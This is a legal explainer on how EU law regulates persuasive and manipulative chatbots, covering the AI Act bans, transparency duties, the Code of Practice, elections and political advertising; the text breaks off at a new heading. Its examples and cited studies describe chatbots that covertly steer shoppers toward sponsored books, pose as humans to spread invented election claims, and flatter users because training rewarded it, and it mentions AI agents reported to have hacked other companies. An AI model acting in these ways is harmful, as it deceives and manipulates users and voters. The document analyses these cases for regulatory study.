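# How regulators treat AI persuasion and manipulation

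## Which rules apply to a persuasive chatbot

A persuasive chatbot is an AI program that converses in ordinary language and, by design or as a side effect, changes what people believe or do. For example, it may sell electricity contracts or argue for a political party. In the European Union, the main law on such programs is the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The relevant rules are spread across four parts of the Act. They apply to different companies from different dates, and one chatbot can fall under several of them.

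Which rules apply to a chatbot depends largely on whether it persuades or manipulates. Persuasion is influence by reasons, information or open appeals that a person can inspect and reject. A chatbot persuades when it tells a customer that a heat pump would lower her heating bill and shows her the calculation. Manipulation is influence that undermines a person's ability to choose freely, usually by hidden means or by exploiting a weakness. The same chatbot manipulates if it detects that the customer is worried about debt and invents a discount that ends at midnight. Many cases are harder to classify. For example, a true but frightening account of what happens to people without house insurance is an open appeal, but it also plays on a weakness.

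Experiments on AI and opinion use two more terms. A static message is a fixed text written by AI that a person reads without replying, such as a leaflet in favour of a congestion charge. The interactivity premium is how much more a conversation with an AI changes people's opinions than a static message from the same AI does. For example, if the leaflet moved readers four points on a 100-point scale and a chat with the same AI moved people six, the premium would be two points.

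### One chatbot, four layers of rules

Suppose a software firm in Lyon builds a sales chatbot on a large language model from OpenAI, and an energy retailer puts the chatbot on its website. Under the Act, the Lyon firm is the provider of the AI system because it develops the system and puts it on the market. The retailer is the deployer because it uses the system professionally. OpenAI is the provider of the general-purpose model, meaning one that can serve many different purposes.

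Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices that the Act forbids outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists harmful manipulation and deception first, and harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities second. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It binds both providers and deployers, so the Lyon firm and the retailer could each break it. Effective sales talk alone does not trigger the ban. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026).

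**The Article 50 duty to inform.** Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that users learn they are dealing with an AI. The legal text, which Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces, makes an exception where this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The duty applies whatever the chatbot talks about and whether or not it harms anyone. In the example, it falls on the Lyon firm.

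Deployers have separate duties under the same article, including labelling deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text or taken editorial control of it. The deployer may therefore have to label a static message, while the provider is responsible for the notice in a conversation. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026). Article 50(1) does not limit how forcefully a chatbot may argue once the user knows it is a machine.

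**The duties on model makers.** OpenAI's duties apply to the model itself, even before anyone builds a chatbot on it. Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms specific to the strongest capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Lyon firm has none of these duties as long as it only builds on OpenAI's model.

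**The high-risk category.** A high-risk system is lawful, but its providers, and to a lesser extent its deployers, have duties such as risk management and human oversight. The category depends on what a system is for. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and assessing credit. The category also covers AI safety components in regulated products. Fines can again reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

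Annex III does not list persuasiveness, so it does not cover the energy chatbot and would not cover most sales and companion chatbots. Its entry on emotion recognition could cover a chatbot that reads emotions from a caller's voice, and another entry covers systems meant to influence votes.

### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

The duty on model makers comes closest to explicitly mentioning persuasion by conversation, but only in a voluntary document. Article 55 of the Act requires makers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify how. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives a method in its Safety and Security chapter. The experts who chaired the drafting expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under these obligations.

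Signatories must assess four risks, whatever their model is for: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. An appendix in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model helps someone to distort strategically what people believe or do. The targets are either large numbers of people or those who make high-stakes decisions, and the means can be persuasion, deceit or messages tailored to the recipient. The definition gives special weight to multi-turn conversations and to influence that people do not notice or cannot reasonably detect. It mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights as possible results.

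The appendix's description is wider than Article 5 because it includes open persuasion, so a model could raise the risk without hiding anything. It is also narrower, because the targets have to be numerous or powerful. It doesn't cover a chatbot that talks one lonely man out of his savings, although Article 5 might well cover that case.

The method has four steps, which a signatory must complete at least before it puts a model on the market.

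1. **Identifying.** Harmful manipulation is on the list automatically. The company has to write scenarios of how it might come about, for example a campaign that uses the model to hold thousands of tailored conversations before a referendum.
2. **Analysing.** The company gathers outside evidence such as research literature, incident records and interviews with vulnerable groups. It tests the model, works out the paths by which harm could occur, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. Monitoring continues after release.
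3. **Judging acceptability.** The company compares the result with risk tiers that it has set out in its own safety framework. The tiers must be measurable and rest on the model's capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company also has to leave a safety margin for errors in the tests and for later gains in capability.
4. **Mitigating.** If the risk is too high, the company can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, or limit access to vetted users. It then starts again from the first step. It may go ahead only once it has found the risk acceptable, and it must otherwise hold back, restrict or withdraw the model.

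Under the Code's testing rules, evaluators must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. For manipulation, that would mean trying the instructions, extra training and tools that a determined campaign would use, so a refusal in an ordinary chat window is weak evidence of safety. The Code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

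The third step is the weak point. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes (2025) that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They must do so in advance, which stops them from loosening the standard just before a launch. But the Code sets no numerical limit on how persuasive a model may be, so two companies could test equally persuasive models, reach opposite conclusions and both comply.

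Outsiders will struggle to compare those decisions. Each signatory sends the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, a report justifying its decision, but must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November 2026 letter in which three civil society groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because the most demanding obligations rely on companies' own declarations.

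Signatories must also report serious incidents within 10 days of learning that their model was involved in a death, or within 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. Those deadlines could matter for companion chatbots, where the harm may fall on a single user.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation (Euronews, 2025).

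Meta, which refused to sign the code, must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. For companies that did sign, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states in its objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET therefore overstates the effect of signing when it writes of a "presumption of conformity" for signatories. According to the Commission, signatories gain less paperwork and more legal certainty.

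### When each rule began to apply

The dates below come from Article 113 of the Act, as amended in July 2026, and from the Commission's announcements. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, on ai-act-law.eu, reproduces the amended article.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original Article 5 bans, including those on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities |
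| 2 August 2025 | The duties on model makers; the chapter on penalties, except fines on model makers |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50; the Commission's enforcement powers over models, including fines; the chapter on market surveillance |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for generative systems already on the market before August 2026; new bans on AI that produces sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
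| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The last two dates come from the AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for Annex III uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by 12. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's formal title, explains in its preamble that the technical standards and the national supervisory bodies were not ready on time. The Omnibus left the manipulation ban in force. It gave older systems four extra months to comply with the rule on marking AI-generated content, but AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, notes that this grace period does not cover the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI.

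Accounts differ on when enforcement of the bans began. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) put the start in August 2026, as did the Commission's announcement, but the chapter on penalties had applied since August 2025.

Both dates are correct, because they belong to different chapters of the Act. The penalties chapter mainly requires member states to set rules on fines. The power to investigate an AI system comes from Chapter IX, on market surveillance. Article 113 sets no earlier date for that chapter, so it applies from the default date of 2 August 2026.

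Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025) reached this conclusion in March 2025, when Commission guidelines still said that the rules on enforcement would apply that August. The law firm also thought it unlikely that anyone could impose a fine before August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) now lists the Commission's enforcement powers and those of national authorities among the rules that start on 2 August 2026. Companies therefore had to obey the manipulation ban for eighteen months before authorities gained the Act's powers to investigate breaches of it. Article 113 does not settle whether an authority may now fine a company for what it did in that period.

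The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes how the AI Office and national authorities divide supervision of chatbots. The AI Office supervises those whose provider also made the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others, including the Lyon firm's.

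The AI Office started by sending model makers formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Its powers extend to ordering a company to withdraw a model, but *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission, 2026) describes technical dialogue with companies as the first tool of choice.

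### Other EU law

Older rules still apply alongside the AI Act, and some may restrict an everyday sales chatbot more readily. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the main consumer law here, forbids traders to mislead consumers or put undue pressure on them, and it does not require the significant harm that Article 5 of the AI Act does. The General Data Protection Regulation limits how a company may use personal data to tailor a chatbot's arguments, with extra protection for data on health and political opinions. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections. This duty also covers chatbots built into those services.

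## How to test a chatbot against the Article 5 ban

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits a chatbot only if several conditions hold together. A tester can therefore take them in order and stop at the first one that the chatbot does not meet. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out four:

1. A company or other organisation places the AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
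2. The system employs a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the aim or the effect of material distortion. This means an appreciable loss of the ability to make an informed decision, which leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique to the decision and the decision to the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, treats this link as a fifth condition.

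The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what Article 5 means. The Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly, partly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines. A borderline chatbot therefore has a good chance of falling outside the ban.

### Release and responsibility

Nearly every public chatbot meets the first condition. A company that offers a chatbot through a website or a programming interface has placed it on the market, even if the chatbot is free. "Use" includes misuse, even misuse that the provider could not have foreseen. The main exceptions are research, testing before release, and private use. A man who asks a chatbot how to talk his brother into selling a car is not a deployer, but a freelance consultant who runs a chatbot for a client's campaign is.

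The European Commission expects providers to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable manipulation, such as safer design, restrictions on use and user controls. Providers should also exclude prohibited uses in their contracts. Deployers must not use the system in a prohibited way or bypass those safeguards. In the energy example, the Lyon firm would have to make it hard for its chatbot to invent deadlines, and the retailer could not instruct it to do so.

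### The technique

Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, for example through images that flash by too quickly to notice or sounds too quiet to hear. A text chatbot will rarely use such images or sounds. But the Commission's examples also include misdirection, which means drawing attention to some content so that people overlook other content, and a chatbot can do that with words alone.

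Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to manipulate people or are objectively aimed at doing so. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam.

The European Commission reads "purposefully" broadly enough that the ban can cover a chatbot that manipulates people even if nobody at the company intended it to. The chatbot may have learned to manipulate from its training data, or because the people who rated its answers during training rewarded manipulation. The ban does not cover "merely incidental" manipulation, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions wherever significant harm is reasonably likely.

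The Commission makes a similar allowance for hallucinations, the false statements a chatbot produces by accident. It applies if the provider has told users about the system's limits and added safeguards, and if the system is neither intended for nor used in sensitive settings such as health, education and elections. With those warnings and safeguards in place, a recipe chatbot that gets the origin of a dish wrong is excused. The allowance doesn't cover a voting-advice chatbot that makes up a candidate's tax plan, but that chatbot breaks Article 5 only if the ban's other conditions are also met.

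### Where lawful persuasion ends

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, however effective it is. According to the Commission, a persuasive system is open about its aims and how it works, gives relevant and accurate information, and lets people weigh that information. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. A system manipulates shoppers if it secretly reads their emotions to offer them more expensive products at a weak moment. A customer service chatbot that reads emotions to help customers, with their knowledge, counts as persuasive.

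Consent also matters, so a language course could use subliminal techniques if it explained them and the learner freely agreed. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it. Complying with data protection and consumer law counts in a company's favour.

The Commission also describes persuasion as aligning the interests of both sides and manipulation as often benefiting the manipulator. This criterion is harder to apply. Most advertising and nearly all election campaigning serve the speaker first, so a one-sided interest can hardly prove manipulation. Openness is a more useful test, but it isn't a complete defence, because the ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, and telling users they are talking to an AI does not make deception lawful.

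### Distortion and harm

The third condition resembles a test in consumer law. The authority asks whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the targeted group. It doesn't have to show that a certain percentage of people changed their behaviour. If the chatbot tailors its approach so closely that the average member is a poor guide, the authority can consider the effect on a particular individual instead.

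The authority also doesn't have to wait for the effect to occur. It needs sufficient indication that the system can produce the effect, based on scientific knowledge and on data about how the chatbot affects people in practice. Accurate information can still mislead if its presentation distorts the person's decision. The third condition isn't limited to purchases, because the European Commission also applies it to the forming of opinions and beliefs.

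Significant harm is usually the harder condition. The main types are physical, psychological, financial and economic. To judge significance, the Commission suggests looking at:

- how severe and intense the harm is, and how many people it affects;
- the context, including harms that build up or combine;
- how vulnerable the affected people are;
- how long the harm lasts and whether it can be reversed.

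A companion chatbot that makes users emotionally dependent and contributes to suicidal behaviour would meet the harm threshold. A chatbot that only uses a humanlike manner to keep people chatting would not, if it is unlikely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm.

Harm need only be reasonably likely, so an authority can act before anyone is hurt. The authority asks whether the provider or deployer could have foreseen the harm and what they did to prevent it. The Commission gives the example of a wellness chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If some users can be expected to follow the advice and have a heart attack, and the provider has not taken suitable precautions, the ban applies even if the provider meant well. The provider would not be responsible for a user's depression if it was caused by events in the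 user's private life that the provider could not have known about.

### Age, disability and hardship

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. For the ban to apply, the system must exploit the vulnerability, materially distort the person's behaviour, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The tester does not have to find a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The tester also does not have to show that the system appreciably impaired an informed decision, because the people concerned may already be less able to make one. Harm that most adults could tolerate may count as significant for a child.

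Extreme poverty counts as a specific economic situation, and heavy debt or temporary unemployment may too. Loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it. A chatbot that talks a lonely man out of his savings could therefore be banned only under Article 5(1)(a), unless it also exploits his age or another listed vulnerability. The energy chatbot that invents a discount for an indebted customer could fall under Article 5(1)(b) if the contract costs her enough.

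When both bans seem to apply, the European Commission tells authorities to decide by the dominant feature. They should apply Article 5(1)(b) if the system targets one of the protected groups and Article 5(1)(a) if the technique would work on people in general.

### A shopping chatbot that pushes sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, early 2026) reports an experiment that provides unusually good evidence about one kind of chatbot. 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

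| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | Ranked them first, without labels | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | Listed them first, with their ordinary descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | Followed an instruction to steer people towards them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with disclosure | Did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
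| Persuading chatbot with concealment | Did the same, without labels, and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Random choice would have produced about 20% sponsored books, and people using the search page did not choose significantly more than that. The neutral chatbot's results did not differ significantly from the search page's. The instruction to persuade raised the share of sponsored choices, while the chat format alone added little.

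Suppose a European online bookshop used the persuading chatbot without labels. It would clearly meet the first condition.

**Technique.** The chatbot looked like an impartial adviser but worked for the sponsors. It praised sponsored books and tailored its pitch to the reader, but described other books flatly or attached warnings to them. It rarely made things up. The flat descriptions and warnings were the tactics most strongly associated with success, but this is a correlation because the models chose their own tactics. Both tactics resemble the misdirection on the Commission's list, and the chatbot's hidden aim conflicts with the Commission's account of persuasion. An authority could reasonably find this condition met, most easily for the version that concealed its intent.

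The version with a warning and labels is much closer to lawful persuasion, yet Salvi and colleagues found no significant difference between its success rate and the unlabelled version's. Two chatbots can therefore have about the same effect on buyers even if one is lawful and the other is banned.

**Distortion.** The 34-percentage-point gap between the persuading and the neutral chatbot is strong evidence that many people made a choice they would not otherwise have made. Only 22.3% of the persuading chatbot's users reported any bias. The bookshop could argue that its customers were content, because the share of participants who kept their book when offered a dollar instead (30% to 39%) did not differ significantly between versions. Once participants learned which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuading versions.

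Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, but people can be satisfied with a decision based on slanted information. The legal condition is about whether they could make an informed decision. It is probably met, though this is arguable.

**Harm.** The case fails here because the books cost between $2.99 and $10, so a customer who ends up with her second choice has lost very little. Large numbers of customers would not obviously change the result. The European Commission lists scale as a factor, but it also writes that the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant". Consumer law has no such threshold, so it is the better route against this bookshop.

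Steering people towards expensive loans or risky investments in the same way could meet the fourth condition. But Salvi and colleagues tested only e-books, and people may be harder to steer when thousands of euros are at stake. An authority would need evidence about the product in question.

### A chatbot that argues for a candidate

Suppose a party puts a chatbot on its website to support its candidate for mayor. The chatbot tells visitors that it is an AI working for the party, and it describes both candidates' housing plans accurately. The party is using an AI system, so the first condition holds, but the second does not. The chatbot's persuasion is lawful even if it appeals to anger about rents and wins over thousands of voters.

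The party then runs the chatbot in a neighbourhood forum, where it poses as a local mother and falsely claims that the rival candidate has a secret plan to close the hospital. This is a deceptive technique, and hiding the AI also conflicts with the Article 50 duty to inform. The excuse for hallucinations does not apply because this is an election. The second condition could still hold even if the party never asked for the story and the model invented it to win the argument.

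The third condition probably holds as well. A voter who switches candidates over the hospital has based her decision on false information. The secret ballot makes it hard to prove that any particular person switched, but the authority only has to show that the deception is capable of having this effect.

Harm is harder to show. The voter is not injured or poorer, and she may never learn that the story was false. But she would have voted differently without it, and the community may have a different mayor as a result. Neither effect fits well among physical, psychological, financial and economic harms. The Future of Privacy Forum makes the related point that profiling voters to target them could affect citizens significantly without causing them significant harm.

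The European Commission's guidelines do mention broader societal harms, which may combine with the main types of harm "in certain cases", and they cite the Act's aim of protecting democracy. They also call for attention to systemic and indirect effects. But they mostly treat societal harm as an addition to harm that individuals suffer. In one example, a chatbot spreads misinformation or hate speech among vulnerable groups, which leads to polarisation and possibly to violence, injuries and deaths. If the hospital story led someone to attack the rival candidate, it would be much easier to argue that the ban applies.

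A court could read the ban more widely and decide that an electorate deceived on a large scale is a group that has suffered "significant harm". Article 5 refers only to such harm to a person or a group, and the Commission's list of types of harm is not exhaustive. But the Commission advises reading the ban narrowly, so a party would have a strong defence until a court rules.

### How much influence escapes the ban

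Critics can fairly object that the terms "purposefully" and "significant harm" in Article 5(1)(a) exclude most chatbot influence from the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the threshold for the ban is high and that parts of it are highly subjective. It doubts, for example, that authorities can easily apply a test that includes influence on people's values and opinions.

Under the Commission's fairly strong reading of "purposefully", a company cannot escape the ban merely because nobody planned the manipulation. But the guidelines give no test for when a learned habit is "merely incidental". Suppose a chatbot flatters its users because flattery earned good ratings in training, and flattered users buy more. The provider can call this a side effect and point to its safeguards, while an authority can call it a technique that the system has learned.

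The Commission says that harms can accumulate or combine to become "significant", that the threshold is lower for vulnerable people, and that likely harm is enough. This guidance is most useful for companion chatbots, where damage may build up over months of conversation. It helps little in showing significant harm to the bookshop's customers, who each lose a few euros, or to the deceived voter.

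The guidelines also point out that other EU laws still apply below the threshold. These laws deal well with the bookshop but less well with the candidate's chatbot, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers only dealings between businesses and consumers. The Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative interface design applies to online platforms, so it would not cover a party's own website. Much of the regulation of the candidate's chatbot is therefore left to data protection and election law.

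Without a high threshold, authorities could threaten the Act's largest fines over an exaggerated sales pitch or a one-sided political argument. But this risk is a better reason for caution about small harms than for leaving out a large deception whose damage is political.

### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

As of early December 2026, no decision or fine under Article 5(1)(a) is known. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes a test of the Act that does not concern manipulation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies, and that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents.

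Authorities have had the Act's investigative powers for only four months, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that the ban is too narrow. Many also started late. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their supervisory authorities, but the European Commission noted in a 2026 report on the list of bans that this was still under way. Anyone who believes that a chatbot breaks Article 5 can complain to the national authority, even if the chatbot never affected them.

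The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added bans on "nudification" apps and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material to Article 5, but left the wording of Article 5(1)(a) and (b) unchanged. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms.

The new bans are easier to apply because they do not require proof of significant harm and the law itself sets out when a provider is responsible. A provider breaks the ban if it releases a system that is intended to make such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. For manipulation, the expectation that providers build in safeguards appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

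## What the rules say about chatbots in elections

A changed vote rarely counts as "significant harm" under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, so other laws have to deal with most election chatbots. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices under the AI Act* criticises the Commission's guidelines on Article 5 for lacking concrete examples about elections.

Which other laws apply depends on how the voter comes to talk to the chatbot. Suppose a city is about to elect a mayor. One voter asks ChatGPT which candidate suits her, and nobody has set out to win her vote. Another chats with a bot on a candidate's website and knows that it promotes that candidate. A third argues about hospital closures in a neighbourhood forum with "Marie", without knowing that Marie is a chatbot run for a campaign.

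### The high-risk entry on elections

Under Annex III, point 8(b), of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. The entry exempts AI whose output people are "not directly exposed" to, such as software for organising a campaign. According to Recital 62, its purpose is to protect the right to vote from "undue external interference".

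The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the entry through examples. A chatbot that a party uses to persuade voters to support its candidate is high-risk, as is one meant to persuade people to stay at home on election day. The entry also covers AI voting-advice tools that ask about a person's views and name the closest party, and systems that optimise the targeting of political advertisements. The classification does not depend on who runs the system or whether it succeeds. An online questionnaire with fixed scoring falls outside the entry because it is not an AI system.

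The exception covers software that schedules rallies or predicts which donors will give again, as well as text generators that draft slogans for party staff to review and deliver. The entry therefore does not apply when a campaign worker uses a language model to draft a leaflet, then checks and distributes it herself, but it does apply when the same model argues with voters directly. The draft is stricter here on conversation than on a static message only because the AI's output reaches voters directly, not because of any finding that conversation persuades people more.

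The candidate's chatbot could still campaign if it were classed as high-risk. The Commission calls political influence a legitimate activity and wants safeguards around it. The duties for high-risk systems do not start until 2 December 2027.

### When a voter asks a general chatbot for advice

Shortly before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested how well general chatbots give voting advice. According to its press release, *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), it compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that show voters which parties fit their views. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien identify the chatbots in *Fact check* as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat. The authority gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for advice.

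The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. There were 15 parties, so these two should have come first in only about 13% of cases if each profile fitted its own party best. The chatbots almost never recommended some parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), even when a profile matched that party's views exactly.

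Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a chatbot tends to pick a party that looks like a safe choice on the voter's side of politics. It can also fail to tell similar parties apart.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on providers to prevent this. It also took the view that AI systems that give such advice should meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but it did not rule against any company. The test showed that the chatbots' advice was poor, but it did not measure whether anyone followed it.

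The authority ran a second test for the municipal elections of March 2026. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that chatbots in this test recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. Chatbots probably have less information about local parties.

Under the European Commission's draft, a system is high-risk only if it is intended to influence voters or an election, not if it is merely "incidentally capable" of doing so. The provider defines the system's purpose. Both points seem to exclude ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not sell it as a voting adviser. But the draft's reason for excluding general chatbots is that they have sufficient safeguards. For example, a chatbot may reply that it cannot give voting advice, or give only neutral facts about parties and procedures.

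The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* concludes that a general chatbot without such a safeguard could count as a voting-advice tool. The paper supports this reading but criticizes the draft for not stating it as a clear rule or explaining which safeguards are enough.

Erikson notes that ChatGPT and Claude often say they cannot give voting advice and then suggest a party or candidate anyway. A refusal that gives way so easily is hardly a sufficient safeguard. But the company would have a good argument from the Act's wording, because failing to prevent a use is not the same as intending it. The European Partnership for Democracy expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026, but even those will not settle the question. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirms that the guidelines do not bind the courts.

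Brazil went further in March 2026, when its Superior Electoral Tribunal banned chatbots from giving any voting advice. Erikson thinks the ban goes too far, because chatbots can help people who know too little about politics to use party platforms or conventional tools. She would instead require companies to adopt election policies and submit them to independent audits.

Some evidence supports her point about access. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. But Zhu also thinks voters should ask chatbots for information about parties, not for a recommendation. A rule like that would keep most of the benefit Erikson describes, and it is close to what the Commission already asks of general chatbots in its draft.

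### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce election risks. This duty does not depend on what a chatbot is intended for. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

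The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. ChatGPT gives many answers without searching the web, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) consider it unsettled how far the law covers those answers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, they argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess. It would be odd to exclude the chat function, because a voter who asks for advice may not notice whether ChatGPT searched the web before answering.

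The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) recommend measures against election risks from generative AI. A company should:

- base answers about elections on reliable sources, such as electoral authorities, and show those sources where possible;
- warn users that answers may contain errors;
- test the system on election questions before release, with outside experts;
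- track how accurate its answers are and act on the results.

These measures would help against a wrong polling date or an invented quotation, but would do less about a chatbot that persuades voters with accurate, one-sided facts. The guidelines mention biased content, but most of the measures concern false or misleading content.

The Commission opened a consultation on a revised version of its election guidelines in November 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026), it focuses on generative AI. The European Commission's *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act* cites rapid change in the technology as one reason for the update. The Commission is preparing separate guidance on AI in elections, which is meant to lead to voluntary commitments, according to its *Targeted stakeholder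 consultation*. EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026) reports that the European Parliament has called for parliamentary scrutiny.

For now, the most useful part of the designation may be the access it gives outsiders. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI, and that independent auditors will check its compliance. The Dutch authority had only the chatbots' answers to work from.

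### Can a chatbot's reply be a political advertisement?

Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. A political advertisement must carry a label showing its sponsor, the election it concerns and whether it was targeted. Anyone who uses people's personal data to target such advertisements online needs their explicit consent. The regulation forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions or health.

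The regulation's broad definition covers messages in any medium, whether paid for or produced in-house, that come from a political actor or are designed to influence a vote. The candidate's chatbot seems to fit, since each reply is a message on the candidate's behalf. The practical duties fit less well because they assume a finished advertisement that someone can label and archive, while a chatbot writes a new message for every visitor. Many of these duties also fall on companies that sell advertising services, so it is less clear which duties a party has for a chatbot on its own website.

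ChatGPT's answer to a voter is probably not an advertisement, because it has no sponsor and OpenAI did not design it to win votes. This would change if a party paid to appear in the answer. Erikson warns of sponsored political content in chatbot replies, and OpenAI announced in summer 2026 that it would open ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe. Major platforms have so far responded to the regulation by refusing all political advertising in the EU. Parties may therefore find it more attractive to run their own chatbots, which need no advertising space.

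The European Commission met stakeholders on 4 November 2026 to review early experience with the law. One aim was to strengthen legal clarity, according to the Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026).

### How many voters a campaign chatbot can move

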